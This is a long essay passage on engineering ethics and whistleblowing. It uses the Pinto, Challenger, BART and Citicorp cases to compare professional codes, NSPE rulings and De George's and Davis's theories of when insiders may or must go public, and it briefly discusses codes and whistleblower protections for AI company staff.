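Gioia blames what psychologists call scripts, mental templates that people use to recognise a familiar situation and respond without much thought. He relied on them because he had so many reports to get through, and his scripts for recalls left out ethics. In his first months he sometimes woke at night wondering whether he had left someone in danger, but the worry faded. The vocabulary used at Ford also discouraged alarm, since its lawyers had banned the word "problem" from public use in favour of "condition". Gioia owned a Pinto throughout this time and later sold it to his sister,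 so he probably did not believe he was concealing a serious danger.

Scripts explain why he passed over the early reports better than they explain his votes. By the first vote he had seen a burned car and raised the case himself, and by the second he also had the test results. In 2016 he gave a more ordinary reason, saying that colleagues already saw him as a bleeding heart who would recall anything and that he had to protect his credibility. Nobody told him to drop the matter, and he did speak up, but he gave way when colleagues asked for evidence he did not have, and again later when they judged the car against its competitors.

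For several years after he began teaching the case to business students, Gioia still thought he had been right. He eventually decided he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

### What the legend gets wrong

Gioia did not know about the cost-benefit memo while he worked at Ford. Yet in his 1992 article he follows Dowie in presenting it as part of Ford's reason for not changing the tank, and adds that it came out in court. Gioia had handled the Pinto file himself and still accepted the legend, so it is not surprising that ethics courses did too.

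The crash tests, the cheap remedies and the April 1971 report don't depend on the memo. But someone who has heard that the memo proves Ford's guilt may decide that the complaint against the Pinto was invented once they learn that the memo concerned rollovers in all makes of vehicle. The mistake can also make weaker claims seem proven, including Dowie's toll of 500 to 900, because the memo is a genuine Ford document that puts a price on burn deaths.

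## How far does the duty to put public safety first reach inside an organisation?

At Ford, the Pinto's crash-test results went up the chain of command, and the engineers who knew about them mostly took no further action. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), if managers overrule an engineer and lives are in danger, the engineer may also have to tell someone outside the organisation. The duty is weaker in practice, because most American engineers work without a licence and hardly anyone enforces the code against them.

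### From the client to the public

The early codes put the client first. The 1912 code of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a predecessor of the IEEE, required members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interest as their first professional obligation. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992) point out in *Engineering Codes of Ethics* that members owed the public little more than accurate explanations of engineering. The code stayed essentially unchanged until 1950, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a code in 1914 that dealt mostly with competition for work and did not mention the public welfare.

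In September 1976 the civil engineers' society adopted a new code that required members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Hoke (2011) explains that the committees behind it thought the public welfare was an engineer's main concern. But the society also had legal reasons to rewrite its code, since the Justice Department was attacking its restrictions on competition. A scandal over kickbacks on an engineering contract had recently forced the US vice president, Spiro Agnew, to resign and damaged confidence in the profession. The board adopted the new wording even though the society's own conduct committee complained that it was ambiguous and hard to enforce.

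NSPE had moved earlier, and already required engineers to treat the public welfare as paramount when BART fired its three engineers in 1972. But it had also added a rule against taking part in strikes in 1965, and NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* shows that it dropped its ban on "collective coercive action" only in 2001. Until then, engineers were supposed to put the public first but could not join a walkout to do so.

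Some societies asked for less. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly quotes a rule of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics that required members only to tell an employer or client what harm to expect from overruling them. By that standard, Thiokol's engineers did their duty by arguing against the launch. Ben Powers, a NASA engineer at Marshall who had told his boss his position, took the same view: "You don't override your chain of command." In its later code, the institute includes the paramountcy clause and asks members to report suspected violations to the proper authority, according to NCEES's *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics* (2019).

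### A duty to report, or only a right

NSPE's current code, revised in 2019, requires engineers to notify their employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate" when someone overrules their judgment and so endangers life or property. The code also forbids them to reveal an employer's confidential information unless the law or the code allows it. The society's Board of Ethical Review publishes advisory rulings on members' questions, and several deal with when an engineer must report a danger outside the organisation.

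In Case 82-5, an engineer on defence projects complained to his managers that a subcontractor's work would cause excessive cost and delay. They rejected his criticisms and put him on three months' probation. The NSPE board decided that he had an ethical right, as a matter of personal conscience, to take his concerns to the proper authority. It found no duty to do so because the dispute was about wasted public money rather than danger.

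The board reached a different result in NSPE's Case 88-6. A city engineer warned that the sewage plant would not have enough capacity if winter storms came while the local canneries were discharging waste. The city administrator ordered her to discuss the problem only with him. When she raised it privately with members of the city council, he removed her responsibility for the plant and threatened to fire her. When the storms came, the plant's ponds were about to spill into the river, and state law required someone to report this. The board ruled that she had failed in her duty by not going to the state's water pollution authority once she was reasonably certain that the city would do nothing and that the public was probably in danger.

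The BART engineers had also taken their concerns to a member of the body that governed their employer. Under the reasoning of Case 88-6, that would have been a reasonable first step. But once the directors had voted to back management, the engineers would have had to go to a state regulator if they believed passengers were probably in danger. BART fired them about a week after the vote, so they had little time to do so. Much of what they complained about, such as poor supervision and trains that would keep stopping, was closer to the defence case, where the engineer had a right, but no duty, to take the concerns further.

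The duty also depends on the strength of the engineer's evidence. In Case 97-13, an engineer inspecting the pavement of a bridge noticed a defect in a side wall, near where a police car had crashed through, killing its driver. He told his client, who asked him to leave it out of his report, and he did. The board approved of the omission because he had only inspected the wall by eye and nothing showed that he was an expert in structures, but he still had to check that the bridge's owner followed up on the defect. A later ruling concerned a quality engineer whose tests suggested that a boiler company's new valves could be unsafe. His supervisor overruled him and then fired him, and he reported the company to a federal agency. The board found the report justified and the firing unethical.

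The distinction is sensible, but it favours employers because they decide which tests to fund. Boisjoly's team spent the autumn of 1985 asking for people and equipment to study the O-rings. An engineer in that position may have only a suspicion because managers would not fund the tests that could confirm it.

### Where the clause runs out

Even an engineer with good evidence may not know whom to tell. NSPE itself acknowledges that the phrase "appropriate authorities" is vague and gives engineers no clear guidance about where to report.

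Most engineers also have no licence. A licensed engineer can refuse to sign a dangerous design by telling the boss that they could lose their licence and their career. State boards counted about 538,000 licensed engineers living in their states and territories in 2025, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2026). Many states let companies use unlicensed engineers for their own products. NSPE counts licensing exemptions of some kind in 53 states and territories, although *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States*, by Musselman, Nelson and Phillips, found fourteen states with no exemption for industry. NSPE says most engineers in industry and manufacturing get no encouragement to become licensed. Boisjoly passed the professional engineer's exam only after the Challenger accident, according to Weil.

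The clause sets no level of acceptable risk. Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that if it meant engineers must never endanger anyone, nobody could build an aeroplane or a tunnel. If it covered only dangers that fall on everybody equally, engineers could ignore a hazard that harmed only children. It also isn't obvious that the astronauts counted as "the public", since they worked for Thiokol's client. Boisjoly asked himself whether he would let his wife or children use the product without any reservations, a test he had learned from a quality manager. Probably no rocket would pass it. Compliance with technical standards is easier to check, but the O-ring joint was too new to have any, and the rear-impact standard that early Pintos failed was only a proposal.

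When engineers disagree, both sides can claim to be putting safety first. Jerald Mason, the Thiokol executive who called for a management decision, was an engineer and had reviewed the O-ring evidence. The supervisor who overruled the boiler engineer was a licensed professional too. Nobody has the job of settling such disputes when they arise. The Board of Ethical Review can give an opinion, but it works from a written account of the facts, usually long after the decision.

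A manager can also treat a safety question as a business question. In Case 61-10, the board held that engineers could not challenge the redesign of a commercial product on ethical grounds, because the redesign raised no question of public health or safety. That is reasonable if safety is not at stake, but the manager often decides whether it is. Ford's April 1971 report presented the delay in protecting its fuel tanks as a saving.

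Finally, a professional society can do little for a member who loses a job for following its code. The board could call the boiler engineer's dismissal unethical but could not reinstate him. In Case 88-6, it acknowledged that engineers who blow the whistle will often lose their jobs, but held that they must still protect the public. The IEEE filed a legal brief in support of the BART engineers and gave them an award six years after their dismissal.

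### Refusing as an engineer

Luegenbiehl and Davis explain what the clause is for by imagining engineering without a shared code. Sometimes an employer would ask an engineer to do something profitable that put other people at risk. She could refuse, but only for personal reasons. The employer could treat her scruples as a defect, like a tendency to make mistakes, and replace her with an engineer who had none.

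If every engineer puts safety first, an employer gains nothing by firing one who refuses to do something unsafe, because her replacement should refuse too. The employer also knows in advance what its engineers will refuse to do. Luegenbiehl and Davis think Robert Lund should have relied on this when Mason asked him to think like a manager. He could have replied that a company that wanted a vice president to think like a manager should not have hired an engineer. It would not have mattered whether Lund had ever promised to follow a code. Davis writes that the profession's answer to that excuse is "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an engineer."

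The argument depends on engineers behaving this way. Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that if engineers don't, the code has no force and Lund had no professional reason to follow it. They take the Thiokol engineers' unanimous advice against launching as evidence that the practice is real. But Lund and Mason were also engineers, and they set that advice aside the same evening, which is evidence against it. Dennis Gioia, who had an engineering degree, voted twice against recalling the Pinto. These few cases suggest that engineers keep to the practice better while doing technical work than after they move into management.

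The defence is still good where nobody can proceed without an engineer's approval, as was probably true of Lund's, but it is much weaker where the employer can ask somebody else.

### What AI staff have instead

People who build AI systems have professional codes too. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, has a general code and approved another for software engineers in 1998 (Davis, 2007, *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics*). Under the general code, members must report signs that a system might cause harm, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The version of the IEEE code that Luegenbiehl and Davis discuss required members to protect the public and to "speak out against abuses", and these obligations limited their duties to an employer.

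Neither code binds people who don't join, and an AI developer can hire whomever it likes. There is no licence for a state board to take away. NCEES, which writes the licensing exams for American engineers, lists no exam in software or AI. The nearest is in computer engineering, which 21 people took for the first time in the year to September 2025, compared with more than 13,000 for the civil engineering exams. Many AI researchers trained as computer scientists, mathematicians or physicists and have never claimed to be engineers, so Davis's answer to Lund would not apply to them.

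A code of ethics also seems unlikely to change what software developers decide. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ACM code, but those participants' answers did not differ significantly from the others'. Participants who already knew a news story about a bad practice were less willing to engage in it, according to Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. But that sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may be more careful to begin with.

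The experiment is good evidence that showing someone a code just before a decision does little. It does not test Davis's argument, which is about what happens when employers and colleagues expect everyone in a profession to refuse. No such expectation could have affected a participant answering questions about imaginary projects. But the experiment suggests that an AI company would gain little by handing its staff the ACM code.

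Two of NSPE's rulings give a better idea of what a code might require of AI staff, because both concern software. In *Software Design Testing*, an engineer has designed software for facilities such as nuclear plants. It passes the existing safety tests but might fail new standards that are about to appear. More testing would cost a lot and delay the software by at least six months, which would put the company behind its competitors. The board ruled that the engineer must explain why more tests are needed and recommend them, so that the company can make an informed decision. The board did not say, in general, how much testing is enough.

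In the other case, an engineer writes code for a pollution monitor that under-reports pollution when power stations are busiest. NSPE concludes that if the company uses it without telling state and federal officials, the engineer must report it. By analogy, an AI employee would have a clear duty to report a company that gave regulators false test results. An employee who thought the company hadn't tested a model enough before release would have a clear duty only to say so internally, unless they could show that the release endangered people.

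A developer's safety policy can be more precise than either ruling, since it can name the tests a model must pass before release. An employee who objects that the company is breaking its policy does not have to argue about what "paramount" means. But unlike a professional code, the policy is written by the employer, who can change it, perhaps just when an employee wants to rely on it.

In TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* (2024), Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, called on the technology industry to adopt professional standards like those of engineers, lawyers and doctors. Licensing AI staff would help only if the law required a licence for the work, and the exemptions for industrial engineers show how easily companies can avoid that requirement. Licensing would also need an exam, which is hard to write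 while experts disagree about how much testing makes a model safe.

Gold also suggests, more practically, that employers promise in their contracts not to tolerate retaliation. A dismissed employee could then sue without first having to persuade a judge that the contract implied such a promise, which is what the IEEE tried to do for the BART engineers.

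## When may an insider go public, and when must they?

NSPE's ethics board told some engineers they had a right to report a problem outside their organisation, and others that they had a duty to. The philosopher Richard De George had made the same distinction in a 1981 paper on the Ford Pinto, which set out general conditions for the right and the duty. His conditions depend on the harm a disclosure could prevent. Michael Davis later rejected this basis, arguing that people must speak out mainly to avoid taking part in a wrong themselves. The two theories lead to different conclusions about several people in the four cases, including Roger Boisjoly and Harley Copp.

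### De George's five conditions

De George offered his conditions as a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other workers in large corporations. According to Lee's *DeGeorge's Conditions*, a university course page that quotes them, an employee may go public about the safety of a product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the employee has told their superiors about the danger; and
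3. after getting no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

The employee must go public if two more conditions hold:

4. the employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

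According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many business ethicists think going public needs a justification because employees owe their employer some loyalty. De George argues that preventing serious harm can outweigh this loyalty. Telling managers first keeps the disloyalty to a minimum, since they may fix the problem themselves. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, gives a fuller version of the conditions, under which a disclosure is "not clearly justifiable" if the employee has not told their immediate supervisor.

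Some philosophers deny that employees owe any such loyalty. The encyclopedia cites Duska, who regards employment as an exchange of money for labour, which he thinks is not enough to create such a duty. Even if he is right, employees have good reasons to go to managers first. Managers may know something the employee doesn't, and innocent colleagues can lose their jobs over a mistaken accusation.

De George's first three conditions don't mention evidence, but the sensible reading is that the employee needs good reason to expect serious harm. He leaves open how good that reason has to be. Read literally, the conditions would let an employee go public on a hunch that happens to be right, but not on excellent evidence that happens to be misleading, and De George can hardly have meant that.

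The conditions also treat all forms of going public alike. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes reporting to supervisory authorities from reporting to the public through the media, which it considers the most ethically difficult. A regulator can check a claim privately before it damages anyone, so an employee should need less evidence to go to a regulator than to a reporter.

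### Why De George excused Ford's engineers

De George thought engineering ethics was creating a myth of the engineer as moral hero and holding up a growing number of engineers as saints. Ford's engineers could easily be cast as villains, since none of them went public about the Pinto's fuel tank before the car was on sale.

He argued that engineers who reported the danger to their managers had done what their job required. The state of the art in engineering set a minimum for every manufacturer. Above that minimum, it was up to managers, regulators and customers to decide how much to spend on safety. An engineer who wanted a safer Pinto should have told the company so, but had no duty to make it accept the engineer's own standard.

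The two extra conditions support this excuse. Ford's reports documented the leaks, but the engineers also needed evidence that would convince an impartial observer that Ford's policy was wrong. When the Pinto went on sale, it broke no federal rule on rear impacts, and other American cars also had their tanks behind the axle. The engineers also lacked strong evidence that publicity would lead Ford to change the car.

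Yet Ford agreed to a recall within a year of Mark Dowie's article, so publicity probably helped. An engineer who went public in 1971 might have had less success, because there had been few deaths and no large verdicts against Ford. But nobody could have known that without trying. De George's last condition requires evidence about the effects of a disclosure, which people can rarely get before they go public.

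De George's division of labour, which leaves the level of safety to regulators and customers, is a reason for disclosure as well as an excuse for the engineers' silence. If the decision was partly the customers', somebody needed to give them the facts. They could not weigh a few dollars against the risk of a fire if Ford had not told them how the car performed in its tests.

### How much proof, and how much time?

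De George's evidence condition can excuse the people who most need to speak. Suppose one engineer can prove that a defect will kill two people, while another has good reason to think there is a 30% chance that a different defect will kill twenty. The second defect's expected toll is six deaths, but only the first engineer could have a duty to go public. De George would allow the second engineer to speak but would leave them to make the choice and bear the risk. Like NSPE's rulings, the condition is also weakened by the employer's control over which tests are funded.

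Much depends on what the employee has to prove. Nobody could have proved that Challenger's joints would fail, but an impartial observer might well have agreed that it was wrong to launch in such cold when NASA could wait. De George's wording allows this easier standard because it requires the employee to show that the company's policy is wrong, and a policy can be wrong even if disaster isn't certain. If whistleblowers had to prove that disaster would follow, they would face the same burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers could not meet.

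It is reasonable to require insiders to exhaust internal channels first when there is time. Holger Hjortsvang wrote memos at BART for more than two years before he and his colleagues approached a director, and the railway still had not opened. Thiokol's engineers had about twelve hours, hardly enough to reach their company's board. Working up the hierarchy also identifies the complainant to every manager along the way.

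Since De George called his conditions a rule of thumb, he presumably accepted exceptions. The reason for going to managers first is that they may fix the problem. That reason no longer applies if nobody inside can act before the harm occurs, or if the managers would use the time to destroy the evidence.

Internal channels have also changed since 1981. *The Morality of Whistleblowing* (Hoffman and Schwartz, 2015), a commentary on De George, discusses audit committees and legal protection. Where an audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts, accepts complaints from staff, they can reach the board without going through their managers, which makes De George's third condition easier to meet. Legal protection affects the duty itself, because it may be reasonable to require someone to go public if doing so would no longer end their career.

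Another objection is that the harm-based view does not distinguish insiders from outsiders. As Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, the view derives from a general moral principle against harm, which applies to everyone. A supplier who came across Ford's crash-test reports would have had as much reason as a Ford engineer to publish them, and would have owed Ford less loyalty. Perhaps an outsider with proof of a lethal defect should speak, but the theory does not explain why people usually expect more of the engineer who designed the tank than of a stranger who found the report.

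*Engineering Codes of Ethics* would explain the engineer's duty by membership of a profession. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), written in the dispute over De George's paper, rejects that explanation and argues that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a similar position. On that view, an accountant at Ford who understood the test results would have had the same duty as an engineer.

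### Davis's three paradoxes

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the "standard theory", his name for the kind of view De George held, does not fit the facts about whistleblowers. He describes "a flood of exceptions that seem to swamp the rule" and groups them into the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure.

The paradox of burden starts from the limits on what people owe to strangers. Ethics Sage's blog post *when should you blow the whistle* summarises the standard theory as a duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. Whistleblowers often sacrifice a lot, as Boisjoly and the BART engineers did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a state regulator in 2015. His family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars dealing with the company's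 lawyers. If the duty applies only when speaking up requires little sacrifice, most whistleblowers had no duty to speak and did more than morality required.

The paradox of missing harm is that the standard theory requires a harm to prevent, but whistleblowers often disclose something that has already happened. Boisjoly testified after seven people had died. Some disclosures concern a wrong that may not injure anyone, such as lying to investigators.

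The paradox of failure concerns whistleblowers who speak in time but don't prevent the harm. BART's directors, for example, heard the engineers' criticisms and voted to back management. Because this happens so often, a sensible employee would rarely have strong evidence that going public will work, so De George's last condition would rarely be met.

All three paradoxes depend on the belief that these whistleblowers had a duty to speak. De George could reply that people like Boisjoly were permitted to speak but not required to, and that they deserve admiration as heroes for doing so. That reply is consistent, but it doesn't match how some whistleblowers see themselves. The three BART engineers later felt that they could not have justified doing anything else, which is how people tend to talk about duties.

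Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends the standard theory, which he traces to De George and Norman Bowie. He argues that the paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the theory or on misreadings of cases such as Challenger and the Pinto. Challenger gives him some support on the paradox of missing harm, because NASA intended to fly the shuttle again and an accurate account of why it had launched Challenger in the cold could have saved later crews.

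De George's defence is less convincing on the burden to the whistleblower. He could say that many lives justify a large sacrifice, and most people would agree in extreme cases. But his own theory includes that sacrifice as a reason why disclosure may not be required. Giving it more weight means that fewer whistleblowers have a duty to go public.

### Davis's six conditions

Davis starts from the observation that most whistleblowers are not bystanders. Oxford University Press's teaching page quotes him as writing that they "are generally deeply involved in the activity they reveal". He therefore derives their duty from complicity, meaning a person's own part in a wrong. Someone must reveal what they know to the public, or to a suitable representative of the public, when:

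1. the information comes from their work for an organisation;
2. they belong to the organisation voluntarily;
3. they believe that the organisation, although legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. they believe that their work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if they don't reveal what they know;
5. they are justified in believing both things; and
6. both beliefs are true.

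These conditions concern only the duty to speak. An employee who does not meet them may still be free to go public, so Davis's theory is an alternative only to the second half of De George's, which covers when employees must go public. Davis's theory also does not separately require employees to try internal channels. Those channels matter indirectly, because if a complaint to a manager would end the wrong, the employee's work will not contribute to it and there is no need to tell the public.

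Davis avoids the paradox of burden because morality generally demands more of people taking part in a wrong than of people who could help prevent one. A driver who comes upon a crash need not ruin himself to help the victims, but a driver who is about to cause one must stop, even if he loses his job for it. An employee whose work feeds a serious wrong resembles the second driver, so the duty remains even when the employee would suffer heavily for fulfilling it. The other two paradoxes disappear because Davis requires neither harm nor any prospect of success.

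### Boisjoly before the commission

Davis tests his theory on Boisjoly's testimony to the presidential commission. Boisjoly had chosen to work at Thiokol and knew about the launch decision from his job there. He believed Thiokol was trying to mislead the government about the causes of the accident. Davis considers this a serious wrong, even though it could not hurt the astronauts, who were already dead.

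The condition about contributing is harder to apply, because Boisjoly had argued against the launch. Davis points out that Boisjoly later helped prepare his superiors to testify about the joint. He had also stopped objecting on the evening before the launch, once the executives would no longer listen, and Thiokol could present that silence as agreement. If he did not give his own account, the company could use both his expertise and his silence to mislead the commission.

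De George's conditions fit Boisjoly's testimony less well. He had told his superiors about the danger, and his memos were good evidence. But Allan McDonald had told the commissioners about Thiokol's original advice four days earlier, so Boisjoly could not be sure how much his own testimony would add to the safety of future flights. If his duty to testify depended on the testimony being likely to save lives, it is doubtful that he had one.

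Davis's explanation is better here. Boisjoly's testimony would have been right even if NASA had scrapped the shuttle the day after the accident. The commission was entitled to know how NASA had reached the launch decision, and he was one of the few people who could explain it. Still, the prospect of future flights gave him another good reason to speak, which Davis's theory leaves out.

### Clean hands

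Davis's theory bases the duty to speak on complicity, which helps with Boisjoly's case but creates a problem in others. If a clerk in Ford's tractor division had found a Pinto crash-test report on a photocopier, the theory would give the clerk no duty to tell anyone, however many people might burn, because the clerk's job contributed nothing to the car. Davis could answer that the clerk has a general duty to prevent harm. But if that duty is strong enough to make the clerk speak, it should also apply to the fuel tank's designer, and complicity is then only part of why the designer must speak.

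Davis's theory also requires wrongdoing, but engineers often worry about dangers that are nobody's fault. Suppose a company's managers consider a warning carefully and reject it because of an honest mistake. They may have done nothing seriously wrong, yet the product is just as likely to kill people. Davis could say that continuing to sell the product becomes wrong once someone has pointed out the danger. That works if the danger is clear, but if experts disagree, the employee would have to decide which experts are right before knowing whether there is any wrong to report.

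On Davis's theory, employees have a duty to go public only if they believe their employer is doing something seriously wrong. Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator, did not believe this of Ford when he voted against recalling the Pinto, so he had no such duty. By his own account, the routines of the job had kept him from seeing the ethical question at all. The theory therefore implies that an organisation can reduce its employees' duties by dulling their judgement. Davis could still blame Gioia for failing to think harder, but that is a different failing from keeping quiet about a known wrong.

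Resignation is also a problem for Davis's theory. An engineer who leaves a company stops contributing to what it does next, so leaving quietly might satisfy the theory even if the public remained in danger. Davis could reply that the engineer's earlier work is still in the product. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads his account as limited to current insiders, and notes that many people find this counterintuitive. That limit would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, formerly of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and Edward Snowden, who exposed surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Davis must either accept that past work can give former employees a duty to speak or allow employees to escape the duty by resigning.

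Kline mainly objects that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers. A disclosure can damage a company's reputation, destroy jobs and lower its share price. Society accepts those losses because the information is useful to other people, and would have little reason to accept them just to give one employee a clear conscience. Complicity is therefore a poor basis for deciding which whistleblowers to protect. Davis's account of what an individual must do could still be right, since a whistleblower's reason for disclosing can differ from society's reason for welcoming the disclosure.

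### The theories applied to the four cases

De George judged the Ford engineers himself, and Davis judged Boisjoly's testimony. The other verdicts in the table come from applying their conditions to the facts of each case, and some are open to dispute.

| Disclosure | De George: permitted? | De George: required? | Davis: required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART engineers go public after the board's vote in February 1972 | Yes, if they had good reason to fear serious harm | Probably not | Only if BART was committing a serious wrong |
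| Thiokol engineers go over their executives' heads on the night before the launch | Yes, if lack of time excuses them from going to Thiokol's board | Doubtful | Yes, if overruling them was a serious wrong |
| Boisjoly testifies after the accident | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| LeMessurier tells the public in August 1978 | Doubtful, because Citicorp was making the repair | No | Yes, if the false statements were a serious wrong |
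| A welder at Citicorp tells the public | Doubtful, for the same reason | No | No |
| Ford engineers go public around 1971 | Only after trying the board | No | Yes, if selling the car was a serious wrong |
| Copp testifies after leaving Ford | Yes | Probably | No, unless past work counts |

The theories mostly agree about BART. The three engineers were fired for approaching Daniel Helix, a board member, which De George would not count as going public. His theory requires employees to go to the board before they tell anyone outside, so BART fired the men for a step it demands. After the board's vote they could have gone to the press or a regulator, but their evidence of danger to passengers was weaker than their evidence of poor supervision and unreliable trains. Davis's theory requires serious wrongdoing by BART. Mismanagement alone would not be enough, but knowingly carrying passengers on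 trains with unsafe controls would be.

The two theories differ more sharply over the night before the Challenger launch. In De George's theory, the duty depends on the chance of success, so a duty to phone Arnold Aldrich or the launch director is easier to defend than a duty to phone a reporter, although the engineers' evidence might still not have met his standard. In Davis's theory, the duty does not depend on the chance of success. If Thiokol's executives were doing serious wrong by withdrawing the engineers' advice, the engineers had a duty to reveal it even if nobody would act in time. That seems too demanding, since a pointless phone call would not have made Boisjoly any less responsible for the joint.

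It is also unclear whether the engineers believed they were witnessing wrongdoing. They thought the decision was dangerous, but Boisjoly said they accepted that it was management's to make. A month later he was sure the company was misleading investigators. On Davis's theory, his duty may therefore have arisen only after the accident, too late to save the crew. De George's theory at least focuses on the evening when a disclosure could have done the most good.

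The Citicorp case involves two problems, the weak joints and the false statements about them. De George's theory applies to the joints. LeMessurier told his client about the danger, the client agreed to fix it, and the repair was preventing the harm. Going public would have helped only by letting people stay away until the welders had finished. Davis's theory applies more naturally to the false statements. LeMessurier had supplied part of the cover story, so his own work contributed directly to deceiving the people around the tower. If that deception was a serious wrong, he had a duty to correct it. An employee who wrote the bank's press release would have had the same duty, but a welder who knew the truth would not, because he contributed only to the repair.

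Neither theory fully explains why it was wrong to hide the danger from the tenants. Oxford University Press's page describes another view, that whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy. This fits Citicorp well, because the secrecy took a choice away from the tenants and neighbours. But it is far too broad as a general rule, since publishing a company's trade secrets would also give other people more choices. Increasing autonomy works better as an additional reason to tell people about a serious danger they face.

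The two theories conflict most clearly over the Pinto. De George held that Ford's engineers could leave the level of safety to others once they had reported the problem. On Davis's theory, reporting it is not enough if the company goes on using their work to do something seriously wrong. The theories mainly disagree about whether an engineer shares responsibility for a decision that a manager has made. De George is right that engineers cannot have a duty to go public over every compromise about safety. But an engineer is still partly responsible for a product that both the engineer and the manager know is unreasonably dangerous, even if the manager made the decision.

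Copp's case is the reverse of Boisjoly's. When Copp testified, many Pintos with the original tank were still on the road, he knew about the test results, and a public trial was a good way to get Ford to act, so De George's conditions probably gave him a duty to speak. But he had left Ford, so on a strict reading of Davis's theory he had no such duty. It would be odd if retiring had ended Copp's duty, since he had just as much information as before and no longer had a job to lose.

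### Whistleblowing as part of the job

Both theories describe a lone employee facing a company, a framing that the political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola question. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they distinguish an "extrema ratio" view, in which whistleblowing is an extraordinary act of individual conscience, from a "deontic" view, in which it is an ordinary duty within an organisation. They think the two views are useful together. In their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, they argue that whistleblowing is a duty when it is part of an institution's practice of public accountability, while individual dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty.

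According to Jing, the people in an organisation hold connected roles, and each can do their job properly only if the others do theirs. When one of them abuses a role, the organisation itself has failed, and the others owe it to one another to expose and correct the failure. *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, also by the same two philosophers, places this duty within an ethics of office, which makes an institution's members the main overseers of its conduct.

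This approach helps explain failures by people who were never likely to go to the press. Stanley Reinartz, the Marshall manager who decided not to tell Aldrich about Thiokol's objections, could have passed them on without heroism, because doing so was part of running the launch properly. De George and Davis focus on engineers who might go public, but Challenger might not have launched if Reinartz had reported to Aldrich as his role required.

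Jing objects that the approach relies on organisations already being open and well run. It offers little to someone inside an intelligence agency such as the KGB, where wrongdoing may be systematic and secrecy is part of the work. The same problem arose at BART, where managers fired engineers for going to the board, a step that a well-run agency would have welcomed. A duty to report inside an organisation is reasonable only if there is somewhere safe to report to. Where there isn't, employees need another theory to decide whether to go outside.

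Other accounts begin with the employee's character or conscience. George Brenkert ties whistleblowing to moral integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he derives the duty to blow the whistle from a duty to prevent wrongdoing, which places him between the two main theories. Like Davis, he focuses on the company's wrongdoing, but like De George, he wants the whistleblower to prevent something. He also considers the person's position in the organisation and their other commitments, so two colleagues with the same information might not have the same duty. This is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to apply, because almost anyone can find a commitment that weighs against speaking out.

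The legal scholars Richard Haigh and Peter Bowal defend whistleblowing as an exercise of freedom of conscience. Jing replies that conscience is not independent of power, which shapes what people notice and feel guilty about. For example, Gioia's early worries at Ford faded as he learned the company's routines. A conscience shaped this way does not reliably warn of danger, which is a reason to prefer conditions for whistleblowing that an employee can check against outside facts.

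### Choosing between the theories

De George's theory is the better guide to when an employee may go public, because it ties permission to the danger other people face and normally gives managers a chance to respond. It works less well as an account of duty, because it requires more proof, and more confidence about the outcome, than employees usually have. A fairer test would be whether the evidence is strong enough that a competent outsider should investigate. Under that test, an employee could have a duty to alert a regulator well before they could prove their case to the public.

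Davis's theory explains why the duty is stronger for some employees than for others. Those who designed the product, signed the approval or helped to prepare the misleading testimony must be willing to sacrifice more than a clerk who only saw a document. But the clerk still has some duty, which grows with the number of people at risk and the chance of helping them. Complicity and the prevention of harm can each be a reason to speak without the other. Boisjoly had both reasons when he testified, while Copp, after leaving Ford, relied mainly on the prevention of harm.

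## How often are whistleblowers punished, and how often do they succeed?

De George's last condition depends on whether going public is likely to work, and Davis's paradox of burden depends on how much going public harms the person who does it. The four engineering cases are a poor guide to either, because there are few of them and teachers chose them for their lessons. Surveys of employees are more useful. In most of them, between a fifth and a half of the people known to have reported wrongdoing say they suffered for it. In one large survey, about 40% of employees who reported something said it led to an improvement.

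### The four cases side by side

| | BART | Challenger | Citicorp | Pinto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who warned** | Three BART engineers | Thiokol's engineers | LeMessurier | Ford's engineers |
| **Authority over the decision** | None | Could only advise, though their vice president could have refused to approve | Controlled the structural design | Could only recommend |
| **Evidence** | Memos on poor supervision and likely breakdowns | Sooty O-rings, tests on cold rubber | Calculations, discussed with a wind laboratory | Failed crash tests |
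| **Cost of stopping** | More checking, probably a later opening | A delay, and perhaps a $10 million penalty | $4.3 million to $8 million | Up to $15.30 a car |
| **Who would pay** | BART and its public funders | NASA and Thiokol | Citicorp and LeMessurier's insurer | Ford or its customers |
| **Result** | Board backed management, BART fired the engineers | Launch, seven deaths | Repair within three months | Car sold unchanged, recall in 1978 |

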